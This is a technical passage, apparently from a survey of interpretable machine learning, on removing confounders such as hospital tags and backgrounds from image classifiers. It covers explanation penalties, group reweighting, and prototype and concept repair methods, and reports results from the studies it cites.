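An artefact branch could in principle show the user which confounder is present. Like ProtoPNet, CausalProto ties each pathology prototype to a real training image, but it doesn't do this for the artefact prototypes. Doing so would allow a message such as "this image contains a ruler like the one in these training images". The message would be a false alarm if the separation had worked, because the ruler would have no effect on the diagnosis. If the separation had failed, the ruler would influence the diagnosis through Z_C, and the message might not appear.

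The classification loss applies only to the averaged prediction, so F is not trained to capture the effect of each artefact on its own. The difference between the averaged prediction and the prediction for the image's own closest artefact prototype is therefore an unreliable measure of the confounder's effect. Comparing the same image with and without an artefact is more informative. If adding a ruler changes Z_S but not Z_C or the prediction, the Z_S branch can show what the model ignored. If Z_C also changes, the user needs an explanation of the pathology branch, because any effect on the diagnosis passes through it.

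## Training against the confounder without silencing the explanation

Masks and separate branches change a network's architecture, but a developer can also keep the architecture and change how the network is trained. One method penalises explanations that highlight the confounder, which requires someone to mark relevant or irrelevant areas in some of the training images. The other changes the training data, or the weight of each group of images, until the confounder no longer predicts the class. Because the first method trains the explanation itself, an explanation that no longer highlights the confounder is weaker evidence that the model has stopped using it.

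### Penalising gradients on marked pixels

Ross, Hughes and Doshi-Velez (2017), in *Right for the Right Reasons*, proposed the loss on which several later explanation penalties build. A person marks the pixels of a training image that should not matter, and the network minimises

loss = classification error + λ × Σ(Aⱼgⱼ)²

Here Aⱼ is 1 if pixel j is marked as irrelevant and 0 otherwise, and gⱼ is the gradient of the summed log probabilities of all classes with respect to that pixel. The strength λ should make the two terms similar in size. The full loss also penalizes large weights. Ross and colleagues chose to shrink gradients on irrelevant pixels instead of enlarging them on relevant ones. A good model's gradients can be small even on relevant pixels, and nobody knows in advance how large they should be.

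The logarithm keeps the penalty active on confident predictions. With two classes and a probability p, the gradient of p with respect to the score is p(1 − p), which is almost 0 when the model is confident. The gradient of log p + log(1 − p) is 1 − 2p, which is close to 1 or −1 for the same predictions.

In one test, Ross and colleagues made tiny colour images that a network could classify by either of two rules, one about the corner pixels and one about three pixels in the top row. The network learned the corner rule every time, but when training penalised it for relying on the corners, it learned the other rule. This took about 1,000 annotated images, 5% of the dataset, but 50 were enough if every training batch included some of them. At intermediate settings the network used a mixture of both rules, so a penalty that is too weak may reduce reliance on a confounder without ending it.

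They also built Decoy MNIST, in which each handwritten digit has a small grey square in a random corner. The square's shade indicates the digit in training but is random in testing. Without the penalty, their network's test accuracy was 55%, compared with 96% on ordinary digits. They report that the penalty overcame the problem.

### Guiding a model with boxes

Marking every confounder is impractical when the confounder is a whole background. Rao and colleagues instead used boxes around the objects and compared several losses. Their energy loss rewards the share of positive attribution that falls inside the box:

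energy loss = −(positive attribution inside the box ÷ total positive attribution)

This is nearly the same as Attri-Net's guidance loss, except that it ignores negative attributions. The L1 loss is the average difference between the map, scaled to a maximum of 1, and a mask that is 1 inside the box and 0 outside. It therefore pushes the map to fill the box evenly, including any background inside it. The energy loss doesn't constrain which features inside the box the model uses.

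This freedom lets the energy loss work with loosely drawn boxes. When Rao and colleagues enlarged the boxes by up to 50%, models trained with the energy loss were almost unaffected, while the L1 models got worse. On Pascal VOC, drawing boxes on only 25 images, 1% of the training data, was enough to raise the share of attribution inside the boxes by up to 23 percentage points. The F1 score, which combines missed and false detections, fell by 0.3 points.

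Those figures describe the maps. To test the predictions, Rao and colleagues used Waterbirds-100, where every training bird has the matching background, and again provided boxes for 1% of the training images. They guided each network either at the input or at its final layer of features:

| Network and guidance | Landbirds on water | Waterbirds on land | All test images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary ResNet-50, none | 39.6% | 53.7% | 70.8% |
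| Ordinary, energy loss at input | 42.4% | 47.9% | 71.2% |
| Ordinary, energy loss at final layer | 56.1% | 60.7% | 78.1% |
| Ordinary, L1 loss at final layer | 57.1% | 55.4% | 77.8% |
| B-cos ResNet-50, none | 37.2% | 43.4% | 68.7% |
| B-cos, energy loss at input | 40.4% | 56.1% | 71.2% |
| B-cos, L1 loss at input | 37.0% | 51.1% | 69.5% |

Neither of the first two groups occurs in training, so higher accuracy on them is evidence that guidance changed the predictions. Rao and colleagues call waterbirds on land the worst group, but landbirds on water had lower accuracy in six of the seven rows. If the worst group is the one with the lowest accuracy, as is usual, the energy loss raised the B-cos network's worst-group accuracy from 37.2% to only 40.4%, and the ordinary network's from 39.6% to 56.1% when applied at the final layer. Results varied considerably between runs, with a standard deviation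 of 7 points for landbirds on water in the ordinary network's best row.

The B-cos network gained less, even though its maps responded best to guidance at the input on Pascal VOC. A well-placed map is therefore a poor predictor of robustness. Guidance with so few boxes also left much of the problem unsolved. AIM reached a worst-group accuracy of 78.1% on the same dataset without any boxes, although its different architecture and training procedure make the comparison rough.

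### Masks from vision-language models

*Concept-Guided Fine-Tuning* (Elisha, Barkan and Koenigstein, 2026) replaces the human annotator with two models. A large language model lists concepts that characterise each class, such as "long beak" and "wings" for a bird. A vision-language model, which finds image regions that match a text, then outlines these concepts in the training images. The method drops concepts that the vision-language model rarely finds and combines the outlines of the rest into a mask. Fine-tuning then raises relevance inside the mask and lowers it outside. AttnLRP, a version of layer-wise relevance propagation for vision transformers, computes the relevance.

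Elisha and colleagues fine-tuned the model on 1,500 images, three from each of 500 ImageNet classes. They report better accuracy on five collections of difficult images, including sketches, artistic renditions and objects in unusual positions, and accuracy also improved for classes left out of the fine-tuning. They found that concept masks worked better than outlines of the whole object. Because these collections differ from ordinary photographs in many ways, the gains don't show how much less the model relies on any particular confounder.

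An automatic annotator can accept the confounder as a useful concept. Elisha and colleagues consider it an advantage that useful concepts may lie outside the object, such as "water" for a duck. On Waterbirds, that concept would direct the model to the background. Similarly, a language model might suggest "chest tube" as a concept for recognizing a collapsed lung on a chest X-ray. Someone who knows the task needs to read the list of concepts before training, which is much less work than drawing masks.

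Elisha and colleagues' method includes a second loss, which trains the model to keep the class it already predicts. They added it because, without it, the maps came to resemble the true outlines closely but accuracy dropped severely. However, if a model calls a healthy patient ill because of a tag, this loss reinforces the error, so a developer who is correcting a known confounder should use the true labels instead.

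### Changing the data or the weighting of groups

The second approach leaves the explanation out of the loss, though one version still uses masks. *Core Risk Minimization using Salient ImageNet* (2022) compares penalizing gradients outside the core region with adding random noise there, which makes the surroundings unreliable as evidence. With noise alone, networks adapted to the noise and did worse on clean images. Omitting the noise from a random half of the training batches gave a better compromise.

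Group-robust training uses labels for the confounder instead of masks. The best-known version, Group DRO, comes from the paper by Sagawa and colleagues that introduced Waterbirds. It minimises the loss of the group with the highest loss:

minimise over all weights: max(L₁, L₂, …, L_G)

where L_g is the average loss in group g, such as ill patients without a tag. In practice, the algorithm trains on all groups but gives more weight to those with high losses. It can also add C ÷ √n_g to the loss of a group with n_g images. A group of 8 images then receives seven times the addition of a group of 392, because small groups generalise worse. A large network can still memorise the few images in a small group and use the confounder for all the others. Group DRO therefore needs strong regularisation, such as a heavy penalty on large weights, or an early end to training.

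Last-layer retraining, also called deep feature reweighting (DFR), is meant for networks that have learned the core feature but give it too little weight. It keeps the earlier layers fixed and retrains the last one on equal numbers of images from each group. In the four-image example, retraining on all four images could change model A's last layer from L + 2T − 1.2 to 2L − 1, the score of model C. If the earlier layers had not learned to detect the lesion, no choice of last-layer weights would help.

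Counterfactual knowledge distillation (CFKD), from the work of Bender and colleagues on blond hair, creates the missing images. A generator changes a training image just enough to flip the classifier's prediction, and a teacher judges whether the class has really changed. If adding a tag to a healthy patient's film flips the prediction to "ill", a doctor would still call the patient healthy, so CFKD adds the edited film to the training data with the label "healthy". These added images mean the method can work even when the confounder and the class are perfectly correlated in the original data, whereas group DRO and DFR need at least some images in every group.

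### A comparison of correction methods

In *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, Delzer and Bender tested these three methods and two others from the ClArC family. Both ClArC methods look for a direction in the network's internal features that corresponds to the confounder. P-ClArC sets every image to the same value along this direction. RR-ClArC penalizes the squared gradient of the score along this direction, which makes it an explanation penalty on internal features instead of pixels.

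The study used five image collections:

- Squares: the class is the brightness of a small square, and the confounder is the brightness of the background.
- CelebA Smiling: the confounder is the opacity of a planted watermark.
- CelebA Blond: the confounder is the person's gender.
- Camelyon17: the task is to detect breast cancer metastases, and the confounder is the colour cast of each hospital's slides.
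- Follicles: the task is to judge the maturity of ovarian follicles, and the confounder is their size.

For each of the first four, Delzer and Bender made two small datasets with 800 training and 200 validation images. In the symmetric version, 98% of each class had its own typical value of the confounder. In the asymmetric version, this applied to only one class, and the other was evenly split. They used Follicles, with 1,507 images, in its original form. This gives nine datasets, on each of which they trained a ResNet-18 and then corrected it with every method. All methods except CFKD received the true confounder labels. For CFKD, a classifier trained on balanced data took the role of the human teacher. Averaged over the nine datasets, accuracy on test images was as follows:

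| Method | Average of the four groups | Worst group |
|---|---|---|
| No correction | 64.7% | 22.3% |
| DFR | 68.8% | 35.8% |
| Group DRO | 71.3% | 48.4% |
| P-ClArC | 75.2% | 47.9% |
| RR-ClArC | 78.9% | 60.5% |
| CFKD | 84.1% | 63.4% |

CFKD had the highest average group accuracy on six datasets and RR-ClArC on two. On asymmetric Camelyon17, DFR had the highest average group accuracy. CFKD left average group accuracy at 75.4% on that dataset and lowered worst-group accuracy from 42.1% to 36.2%.

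DFR's overall result was weak because it usually had almost no error to learn from. Except on Follicles, each small group had only 8 training images, so DFR retrained the last layer on 32 images in total, and in most cases the network already classified these perfectly. On Follicles, with 93 images per group, DFR raised average group accuracy from 72.5% to 82.7%. Its inventors recommend retraining on images that the network has not seen, but Delzer and Bender avoided this to give all methods the same data.

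Small groups also made tuning unreliable. With two validation images in a group, a model's accuracy on that group can only be 0, 50 or 100%, so one image can determine which version of the model the developer keeps.

The other main cause of failure was the lack of confounder labels. Delzer and Bender tried to obtain them with spectral relevance analysis (SpRAy), which groups images by the similarity of their attribution maps so that a person can look for suspicious clusters. The labels were consistently accurate only on Squares, and on four of the nine datasets they were too poor to use at all. In one of the small groups that SpRAy identified in the symmetric watermark dataset, only 20% of the images had the right label. SpRAy's labels reduced RR-ClArC's performance the most. Its average group accuracy on Follicles fell from 79.8% to 68.8%, below that of the uncorrected network.

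The ranking warrants some caution because Bender co-invented CFKD. The artificial teacher also made CFKD look less laborious than it would be in a clinic. The teacher judged four edited versions of every training and validation image, so a dataset of 1,000 images would require 4,000 decisions from a doctor. The comparison included no penalty on marked pixels, so it doesn't establish which of the two routes is better overall. RR-ClArC's success does show that a gradient penalty can make predictions more robust, since the scores come from test images in which the confounder often contradicts the class.

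### How a penalty can silence the map

A penalty on the explanation can also remove the confounder from the map and leave it in the prediction. Ross and colleagues argue that if explanations faithfully describe a model's behaviour, constraining them should change that behaviour. A gradient describes only what happens when a pixel changes slightly. Suppose a hospital tag has a strength t, from 0 for no tag to 1 for a fully visible one, and adds this term to the score for "ill":

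tag term = 2 ÷ (1 + e^(−20(t − 0.5)))

The term rises steeply around t = 0.5 and is almost flat at both ends:

| Tag strength t | Tag term | Gradient |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.0001 | 0.002 |
| 0.25 | 0.013 | 0.27 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 10 |
| 0.75 | 1.987 | 0.27 |
| 1 | 1.9999 | 0.002 |

Let the full score be h + tag term − 1, where h is the evidence from the heart, and let the model classify a patient as ill if the score is above 0. A healthy patient with h = 0.2 has a score of 1.2 with the tag and −0.8 without it, so the tag causes the wrong diagnosis. The gradient map of the tagged film gives the heart a value of 1 and the tag 0.002, so a reader would conclude that the diagnosis rests on the heart.

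The same flatness makes the penalty ineffective. If the tag term were simply 2t, the gradient would be 2 and its square 4. With the curved term, the squared gradient is about 0.000003 on films with a full tag and on films with none. If the training data contain only those two kinds of film, both models make essentially the same predictions, but the penalty is much smaller for the model whose reliance on the tag doesn't show up in the gradient. Taking the gradient of log probabilities doesn't solve this, because the flatness lies inside the network and not in the final conversion to a probability.

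Varying the tag's opacity during training can help, because the loss would then measure the steep part of the curve. If the developer can make paired copies of an image, with and without the tag, the loss can penalise the squared difference between their scores, which is about 4 for both the straight and the curved term.

Losses based on contributions have a different weakness. With the earlier score L × (1 + 2T), a complete map can assign everything to the lesion even though the tag triples the score. Both this score and the additive score L + 2T equal 3 on a tagged film with a lesion. With a box around the lesion, the share of attribution inside the box is 1/3 for the additive model and 1 for the multiplicative one, so the energy loss rewards the model whose map omits the tag. B-cos maps can omit a confounder in the same way, and this could also explain why the tag disappeared from Attri-Net's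 class centre after guidance.

The losses permit these constructions, but a trained network may never arrive at one. The gains on unseen groups in Waterbirds-100 suggest that guidance often reduces reliance on the confounder.

### Corrected models under other explainers

Friedrich and colleagues checked whether maps and predictions improve together. They corrected small networks with six methods and measured how strongly three explainers marked the confounder, on a scale where lower is better. RRR is the original penalty on input gradients, and RRR-G applies the same idea to Grad-CAM. The counterexample method adds copies of training images with the decoy square removed. These are the results for handwritten digits:

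| Training | Test accuracy | Input gradients | Grad-CAM | LIME |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 78.9% | 23.1 | 38.7 | 59.8 |
| RRR | 98.8% | 0.0 | 13.3 | 32.1 |
| RRR-G | 97.4% | 11.9 | 1.5 | 33.3 |
| Counterexamples | 98.9% | 7.3 | 14.7 | 36.9 |

All three corrections restored, or nearly restored, the 98.8% accuracy of a network trained without decoys. Each penalty had by far its largest effect on the explainer used in training. The RRR and counterexample models were about equally accurate, and Grad-CAM and LIME gave them similar values. Only their input gradient scores differed clearly, at 0.0 for RRR and 7.3 for counterexamples, and RRR's training penalty used input gradients. The score of 0 therefore overstates how much better the RRR model is.

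LIME still marked the decoy fairly strongly in all of the corrected networks. The networks may still have relied on the decoy to some extent, or LIME may mark a conspicuous square in any network. Training a control network with uninformative decoys could distinguish between these possibilities.

HINT rewards a classifier when its Grad-CAM maps mark the relevant area, but doesn't penalise it when they mark the confounder. On small pictures of clothing, test accuracy was 58.2%, the same as without correction, and the input-gradient value for the confounder rose from 25.0 to 29.4. Only the Grad-CAM value improved, falling from 34.8 to 27.8, so a developer who looked at Grad-CAM alone would have seen progress.

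The results on the ISIC skin images are harder to interpret. RRR-G lowered the Grad-CAM value from 35.2 to 0.9, and accuracy stayed at 88.4%. Friedrich and colleagues regard the cleaner explanations as a sign that the correction worked, but we would also expect accuracy to stay the same if only the map had changed. Their test accuracies can't distinguish between these two explanations. Paired images with and without a coloured patch, like those of Nauta and colleagues, could.

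Another of their checks put the masks in arbitrary places. RRR raised accuracy on the digits by 19.9 points with correct masks but only 3.3 with arbitrary ones, so most of its benefit came from the annotation. A related penalty, CDEP, gained 18.2 points with correct masks and 17.8 with arbitrary ones, so information about the confounder's location contributed almost nothing to its gain. This control only requires training the model again with misplaced masks.

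### When another confounder takes over

Suppressing one confounder can increase reliance on another. *Removing Spurious Features can Hurt Accuracy and Affect Groups Disproportionately* (2020) proves this for linear models that fit the training data with the smallest possible weights. Suppose two tags always appear together and the data require their weights to add up to 2. The smallest weights, measured by the sum of their squares, are 1 and 1. If the developer removes the second tag, the first gets a weight of 2, so the score of an image with only the first tag shifts by 2 instead of 1.

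Friedrich and colleagues may have found a case of this in the skin images. After they penalised attention to the coloured patches, the maps showed that the model was using the dark corners in some of the photographs. The maps could show this because the penalty covered only the patches. A penalty on everything outside the lesion would also have discouraged the map from showing the corners, whether or not the model used them.

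Ross and colleagues turned this substitution into a search method. They train a model, mark the pixels with the largest gradients, and train a second model that is penalised for relying on them. Repeating this yields a series of models that rely on different features. On the tiny colour images, the second model found the other valid rule and the third had low accuracy, which indicated that no rules were left to find. The method needs no annotation, but it penalises core features as readily as confounders, so an expert must choose among the models.

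### Testing a model after explanation training

The first safeguard is to measure score changes and flips on paired copies of the images, with and without the tag. The assessor also tests intermediate tag strengths, because a faint tag can have an unexpectedly large effect. Suppose that before the penalty, removing the tag lowered the score by 2 on average, and confounder sensitivity was 0.75. If both values are near 0 afterwards, the correction probably worked. If confounder sensitivity is 0.02 but removing the tag still lowers the score by 1.9, the classifier still relies on the tag and the penalty has only hidden this from the map.

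The assessor should also use an explainer that played no part in training, preferably one that works differently, because another method based on gradients at the original image would miss the saturated tag too. Integrated Gradients adds up gradients along a path from a reference image to the original. It would give the tag its full value of 2 if the reference image has no tag and the path fades the tag in. A method that hides parts of the image would also find the tag. Neither kind of explainer is reliable for every confounder, so the assessor still needs a control model.

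Finally, the developer must repeat the disclosure test with the penalty in place, because a map that revealed tags before explanation training may no longer do so. The developer should train the second copy, which is meant to rely on the tag, with the same penalty and a stronger confounder, or weaken the penalty until the copy does rely on the tag. The test matters most for a tag in the penalised area that still changes the prediction. A tag in the permitted region tests less, because the penalty never discouraged the map from marking that region. If the map omits the tag in the penalised area, a clean map from the final model is not evidence that the model ignores tags there.

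Changing the data or the group weights does not directly reward the model for hiding a confounder, so it is the safer choice when the developer has enough counterexamples or can make realistic ones. It can still alter the features the explanation depends on, so the disclosure test is necessary here too. A penalty on the explanation is most useful when counterexamples are missing and the confounder is in a known location away from the core feature.

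## Repairing a trained model through its explanation

A developer who has trained a prototype or concept model can try to remove a confounder without drawing masks or collecting counterexamples. Someone who knows the task reads the model's global explanation, which lists the prototypes or concepts for each class, and marks the entries that show a confounder, such as a hospital tag. The developer removes these entries and adjusts the rest of the model, because the other weights were trained to work with the tag's weight. The developer then tests the model on paired images and reads the new list, which may contain a new confounder.

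A tag prototype stands for the same unwanted feature on every film, so marking it once can replace masking many films individually. However, the person can only mark what appears in the list, and a prototype that looks like a heart border may also respond to a tag.

### Marking prototypes to forget or keep

The simplest repair is to delete the tag prototype and fine-tune the rest of the network. In *Concept-level Debugging of Part-Prototype Networks*, Bontempelli, Teso and colleagues (2022) point out that a remaining prototype can then learn the tag. Freezing the other prototypes and refitting only the last layer prevents this. But a model that relied heavily on the tag may have no other good prototypes, in which case its accuracy suffers.

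Their method, ProtoPDebug, stores what the person has rejected. For each prototype of a ProtoPNet, the person looks at the five or ten training images that match it best. If a match covers a confounder, the program cuts out the box that contains 95% of the prototype's activation and adds it to a set of forbidden patches, either for one class or for all of them. The person can also add good matches to a set of patches to keep. Fine-tuning then adds two weighted terms to the ordinary loss:

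forgetting loss = average over classes of the highest similarity between a class's prototypes and its forbidden patches

remembering loss = −(average over classes of the lowest similarity between a class's prototypes and its patches to keep)

The similarity is the same one ProtoPNet uses for its predictions. In the earlier example, it was 9.21 for an exact match and 0.69 at a squared distance of 1. Suppose one of two classes has a forbidden tag and the forgetting loss has a weight of 100, as in the bird experiments. A prototype that matches the tag exactly adds about 460 to the loss, and one at a squared distance of 1 adds about 35. The remembering loss raises the lowest similarity, so it pulls all of a class's prototypes towards the patches to keep and could leave them showing the same thing.

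The first experiment used five CUB bird species, with a coloured square pasted onto the training images of three of them, a different colour for each. With one marked example per square, ProtoPDebug did as well on test images without squares as a ProtoPNet trained on clean photographs. IAIA-BL, an earlier method that penalises prototypes for responding to pixels marked as irrelevant, fell short of the clean model even with a mask for every training image. ProtoPDebug did occasionally learn a prototype for the water behind a bird, which nobody had marked as irrelevant.

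The second experiment used natural backgrounds and the five bird species they affected most. In each round, ten laypeople judged whether a patch covered part of the bird or only the background, and the researchers forbade the patch if 80% chose background. The participants took six seconds per image on average and agreed 96% of the time. The original model relied on branches for two species and on sky for a third. After the first correction, sea appeared as a new confounder for another species, and after the second, every prototype passed. The average F1 score rose from 0.56 to 0.69, but the benefit was uneven, with two species gaining 0.26 each and the other three between 0.01 and 0.06.

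Bontempelli and colleagues had members of their own lab mark the prototypes for chest X-rays, using the COVID-19 data of DeGrave and colleagues. They trained on 250 positive and 7,390 negative films and tested on 597 positive and 1,147 negative films from other collections. F1 rose from 0.26 to 0.54 after the repair. Calling every test film positive would give an F1 of 0.51 for the positive class, or 0.26 averaged over both classes. If the reported score is for the positive class, the repaired model barely beats calling every film positive, and if it is the average, the original model did no better than that.

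ProtoPDebug's forgetting loss penalises the explanation, as did the penalties on attribution maps in the previous section. After fine-tuning, a list of prototypes with none tagged as a confounder is therefore weaker evidence that the model doesn't rely on confounders than it was before.

### A set of near-optimal last layers

ProtoPDebug needs a new training run after every round of marking. *Rashomon Sets for Prototypical-Part Networks* (Donnelly, McTavish and colleagues, 2025) presents Proto-RSet, which instead computes in advance a large set of last layers that fit the training data almost equally well, known as a Rashomon set. A person can then remove prototypes by choosing among these layers, without retraining.

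The method fixes the network and its prototypes, so only the weights w of the last layer can change. Finding the best weights, w*, is then an ordinary logistic regression problem. Near w*, the training loss ℓ is approximately

ℓ(w) ≈ ℓ(w*) + ½ (w − w*)ᵀ H (w − w*)

where H is the matrix of the loss's second derivatives. The near-optimal set contains all weights whose loss is at most θ, which Donnelly and colleagues usually set to 1.1 times the minimum. Geometrically this set is an ellipsoid around w*. They let each prototype count only towards its own class, which keeps the computation manageable. With 2,000 prototypes and 200 classes, H then has 4 million entries instead of 160 billion.

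Removing a prototype means requiring its weight to be 0, and the last layers that meet this requirement form a plane. If the plane cuts the ellipsoid of near-optimal last layers, the intersection is a smaller ellipsoid, and the person can go on to remove another prototype. If the plane misses the ellipsoid, every near-optimal last layer uses that prototype, and the program reports this.

Suppose a heart prototype and a tag prototype each have a best weight of 1, the minimum loss is 2, and θ is 2.2, so the loss can rise by at most 0.2. Suppose also that H has 1 on its diagonal and 0.8 elsewhere, because the two prototypes usually respond to the same films. Setting the tag's weight to 0 and leaving the heart's at 1 raises the loss by 0.5, which is over the limit. If the heart's weight also rises to 1.8, the loss increases by only 0.18, so the tag can be removed. If the off-diagonal entries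 of H are 0.2 instead of 0.8, even the best adjustment raises the loss by 0.48, and the program does not allow the removal. Donnelly and colleagues give a real case in which removing one prototype roughly doubled the weight of another that looked fairly different.

They computed these sets for three image collections and six networks, in under 20 minutes each. Removing a prototype took at most a few seconds, and test accuracy held steady when they removed up to 100 prototypes at random. But θ limits the loss on the training data, which contain the confounder. If the tag predicts illness almost perfectly in those data, any last layer that doesn't use the tag may have a much higher loss. Removal is then most likely to fail when the model relies on the tag most.

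### The user study with coloured patches

To test the method with laypeople, Donnelly and colleagues pasted a square onto every training image of 100 CUB species, with a different colour for each species, and left the other 100 species unchanged. The validation and test images had no squares. They trained ProtoPNet many times, picked the model with the largest gap between training and validation accuracy, and confirmed by eye that some of its prototypes showed squares. They raised θ to 1.2 times the minimum loss for this study, because loss on confounded data is a less accurate guide to performance.

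Of 51 people who completed the task, the researchers rejected 20. These had either found at most two of 27 clearly confounded prototypes or removed more than two prototypes that came from images without a square. The remaining 31 participants removed 80.8 of the 1,509 prototypes on average and needed 33.6 minutes to produce a corrected model. The researchers then applied three other methods to each participant's selection:

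| Method | Computing time | Change in validation accuracy (standard deviation) |
|---|---|---|
| ProtoPDebug | 93.7 min | +0.8 points (10.4) |
| Weights set to 0 | 0.0 min | −6.4 points (2.9) |
| Weights set to 0, last layer retrained | 8.4 min | −0.6 points (0.6) |
| Proto-RSet | 2.1 min | −0.5 points (0.7) |

The loss of 6.4 points in the second row shows why the remaining weights need adjusting. Retraining the last layer preserved accuracy about as well as Proto-RSet, but it penalises weight on the removed prototypes without forcing it to zero, and these prototypes regained some weight in the tests with random removals. ProtoPDebug had the best average, but some of its models lost a lot of accuracy. It also ran in a single pass here, although it is meant for several rounds of marking.

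The validation images had no squares, so the accuracy figures show that Proto-RSet did little damage, but not whether it made the model more robust. Accuracy on these clean photographs did not improve. A direct test would paste one species' square onto photographs of another species and count how many predictions flip, before and after the repair. Two in five people also failed the task and had their submissions rejected, even though the confounder was a brightly coloured square.

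### Removing and retraining concepts

In *Debugging Concept Bottleneck Models Through Removal and Retraining*, Enouen and Galhotra (2025) studied repair in PIP-Net, whose prototypes they treat as concepts, and in Post-hoc CBM, where a pretrained vision-language model scores named concepts and a linear layer combines the scores. They argue that removing concepts alone is not enough, because the remaining concepts may partly encode the removed ones, and a model that relied mainly on the removed concepts may have too little left to predict well.

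Their method, CBDebug, uses the rejected concepts to label the training images before the developer retrains the model. It records how strongly each image activates these concepts, so nobody has to annotate the confounder by hand. To weight the images, it pairs the activations with the true classes and makes a second set of pairs by shuffling the classes. A small classifier estimates the probability η that a pair came from the shuffled set, and the image receives the weight

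u = η ÷ (1 − η)

In the earlier X-ray example, tagged films of ill patients make up 0.475 of the training data and untagged films of ill patients 0.025. After shuffling, each combination makes up 0.25. The weights are therefore 0.25/0.475 = 0.53 for the tagged films and 0.25/0.025 = 10 for the untagged ones, so both groups count equally in retraining. Because a few images with large weights can make training unstable, CBDebug also alters images with low weights by adding rejected concepts to them. For PIP-Net it pastes in patches that show these concepts, and for Post-hoc CBM it blends in pictures of them. The class label stays the same.

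Six computer science students marked concepts for both models, on Waterbirds and on the cats and dogs of MetaShift. Worst-group accuracy was as follows:

| Method | PIP-Net, Waterbirds | PIP-Net, MetaShift | Post-hoc CBM, Waterbirds | Post-hoc CBM, MetaShift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 71.9% | 52.4% | 25.8% | 84.5% |
| Removal only | 74.4% | 55.0% | 13.9% | 73.9% |
| Removal, ordinary retraining | 72.5% | 53.3% | 33.2% | 84.4% |
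| ProtoPDebug | 71.6% | 52.4% | – | – |
| CBDebug | 79.4% | 57.3% | 51.9% | 89.3% |

Removal alone helped PIP-Net slightly and harmed Post-hoc CBM. Enouen and Galhotra suggest this is because PIP-Net had 100 to 200 concepts and Post-hoc CBM only 10 to 30, so removal left Post-hoc CBM with fewer useful concepts. Ordinary retraining undid part of PIP-Net's small gain. CBDebug did better than the other methods in all four columns, although its result for Post-hoc CBM on Waterbirds had a standard deviation of 16 points. Weighting without altered images reached 55.6% in that column. ProtoPDebug did not help in this comparison, although it helped in its own bird experiments, where the models had only two prototypes per species and fewer places for a background to reappear.

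The students agreed on which image patches to reject in 98% of cases on Waterbirds and 82% on MetaShift. For the named concepts of Post-hoc CBM, agreement was only 51% and 45%. A name like "beach" apparently helped the students less than a set of patches in deciding whether the model should use the concept, even though the name is easier to read.

A language model can also decide which concepts to reject. Enouen and Galhotra had GPT-3.5-turbo judge the concepts for recognising blond hair in CelebA, where gender is the confounder. Using these judgments, CBDebug raised worst-group accuracy from 8.7% to 51.3% but lowered average accuracy from 76.2% to 68.7%. On Waterbirds, removing the concepts that the language model rejected without retraining the classifier lowered worst-group accuracy from 25.8% to 2.5%.

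### Suppressing prototypes in medical models

A medical PIP-Net can have few enough prototypes for a doctor to check them all. In PIP-Net models for mammograms, many prototypes may lie outside the diseased areas. *Prototype-based Interpretable Breast Cancer Prediction Models* (2024) reports one run in which only 16 of 48 prototypes represented the abnormal regions. The other 32 are worth inspecting, but some may show normal tissue that is legitimate evidence against cancer.

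De Santi, Schlötterer and colleagues (2024) had two radiologists do such an inspection in *PIPNet3D*, which extends PIP-Net to three-dimensional brain scans. Five models were trained on different splits of the data to distinguish 243 patients with Alzheimer's disease from 307 people with normal cognition, and together they had 35 prototypes. The radiologists rated each prototype on a six-point scale for whether it lay in a region the disease typically affects and whether its appearance fitted the class it supported. On average across the models, 70% of the prototypes had a coherent location and 90% had a coherent appearance.

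The researchers suppressed the prototypes whose appearance did not fit the class they counted towards. One of them counted towards "normal" although it showed enlarged ventricles, a possible sign of Alzheimer's disease. Balanced accuracy stayed at 82%, sensitivity fell from 76% to 74%, and none of the differences was statistically significant.

This is weak evidence that suppression is harmless in general. The coherence rates imply that De Santi and colleagues suppressed only four of the 35 prototypes, and none in one of the five models. With only five models, the test could also have missed a moderate effect. The researchers did not plant a confounder or test on scans from another source, so the experiment doesn't show whether suppression made the predictions more robust. Incoherent prototypes aren't necessarily confounders, either. The researchers note that some may reflect signs of the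 disease that doctors don't yet know or can't see.

### How repairs fail

Retraining can restore a removed feature. Enouen and Galhotra removed background concepts from Post-hoc CBM, but after ordinary retraining the top concepts included "water" for waterbirds and "bamboo" for landbirds. Donnelly and colleagues examined models corrected using the marks of one participant, who had found all 27 clearly confounded prototypes. After ProtoPDebug, 21 prototypes still focused mainly on a coloured square, compared with 7 after Proto-RSet. The participant had overlooked those 7, so another round of marking could remove them, whereas ProtoPDebug can relearn a square that the person has already rejected. An assessor can check whether retraining has brought the tag back by measuring its effect on paired images right after the removal and again after retraining. If the effect is small at first and large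 later, the tag has returned.

If another prototype also responds to the confounder, the confounder may be gone from the list of prototypes but still change the score. Suppose a tag raises the tag prototype's score by 3 and the heart prototype's score by 0.5, and both have a weight of 1, so the tag's total effect is 3.5. After the removal in the Proto-RSet example, the heart's weight is 1.8, so the tag still adds 0.9, almost twice the 0.5 it added through the heart before. Comparing copies of an image with and without the tag reveals this effect, and comparing each prototype's contribution on the two copies shows which one is responsible. Something similar may have happened after CBDebug in Post-hoc CBM. The top concepts for Waterbirds no longer included backgrounds, yet worst-group accuracy was still 22 points below the average. A concept such as "duck-like body" could score higher when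 the picture contains water, though a gap in group accuracy can also have other causes.

The person may also remove a core feature. In a model for classifying skin lesions, Donnelly and colleagues found ten prototypes that seemed to lie off the lesion or to duplicate others. Removing nine of them raised test accuracy from 70.4% to 71.0%. Proto-RSet blocked the removal of the tenth, and when the researchers removed all ten anyway, accuracy fell to 57.9%. They regard the block as a useful warning against an unreasonable change. But the test images came from the same collection as the training images, so accuracy would also have fallen if the tenth prototype had been a confounder that helped the model classify images from that collection.

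Testing on data without the training correlation can separate these two cases. The X-ray classifier described earlier was 94.9% accurate on the confounded set and 76% accurate on the balanced set. If a repair brings both to 90%, accuracy fell on the confounded set because the classifier stopped relying on the tag. If accuracy falls on both sets and the tag's effect on paired images is unchanged, the person has probably removed a core feature. Sometimes a feature is core for one class and a confounder for another, as snow is for "winter" and "wolf". ProtoPDebug lets the person forbid such a feature for a single class, while CBDebug treats a rejected concept as spurious for the whole task.

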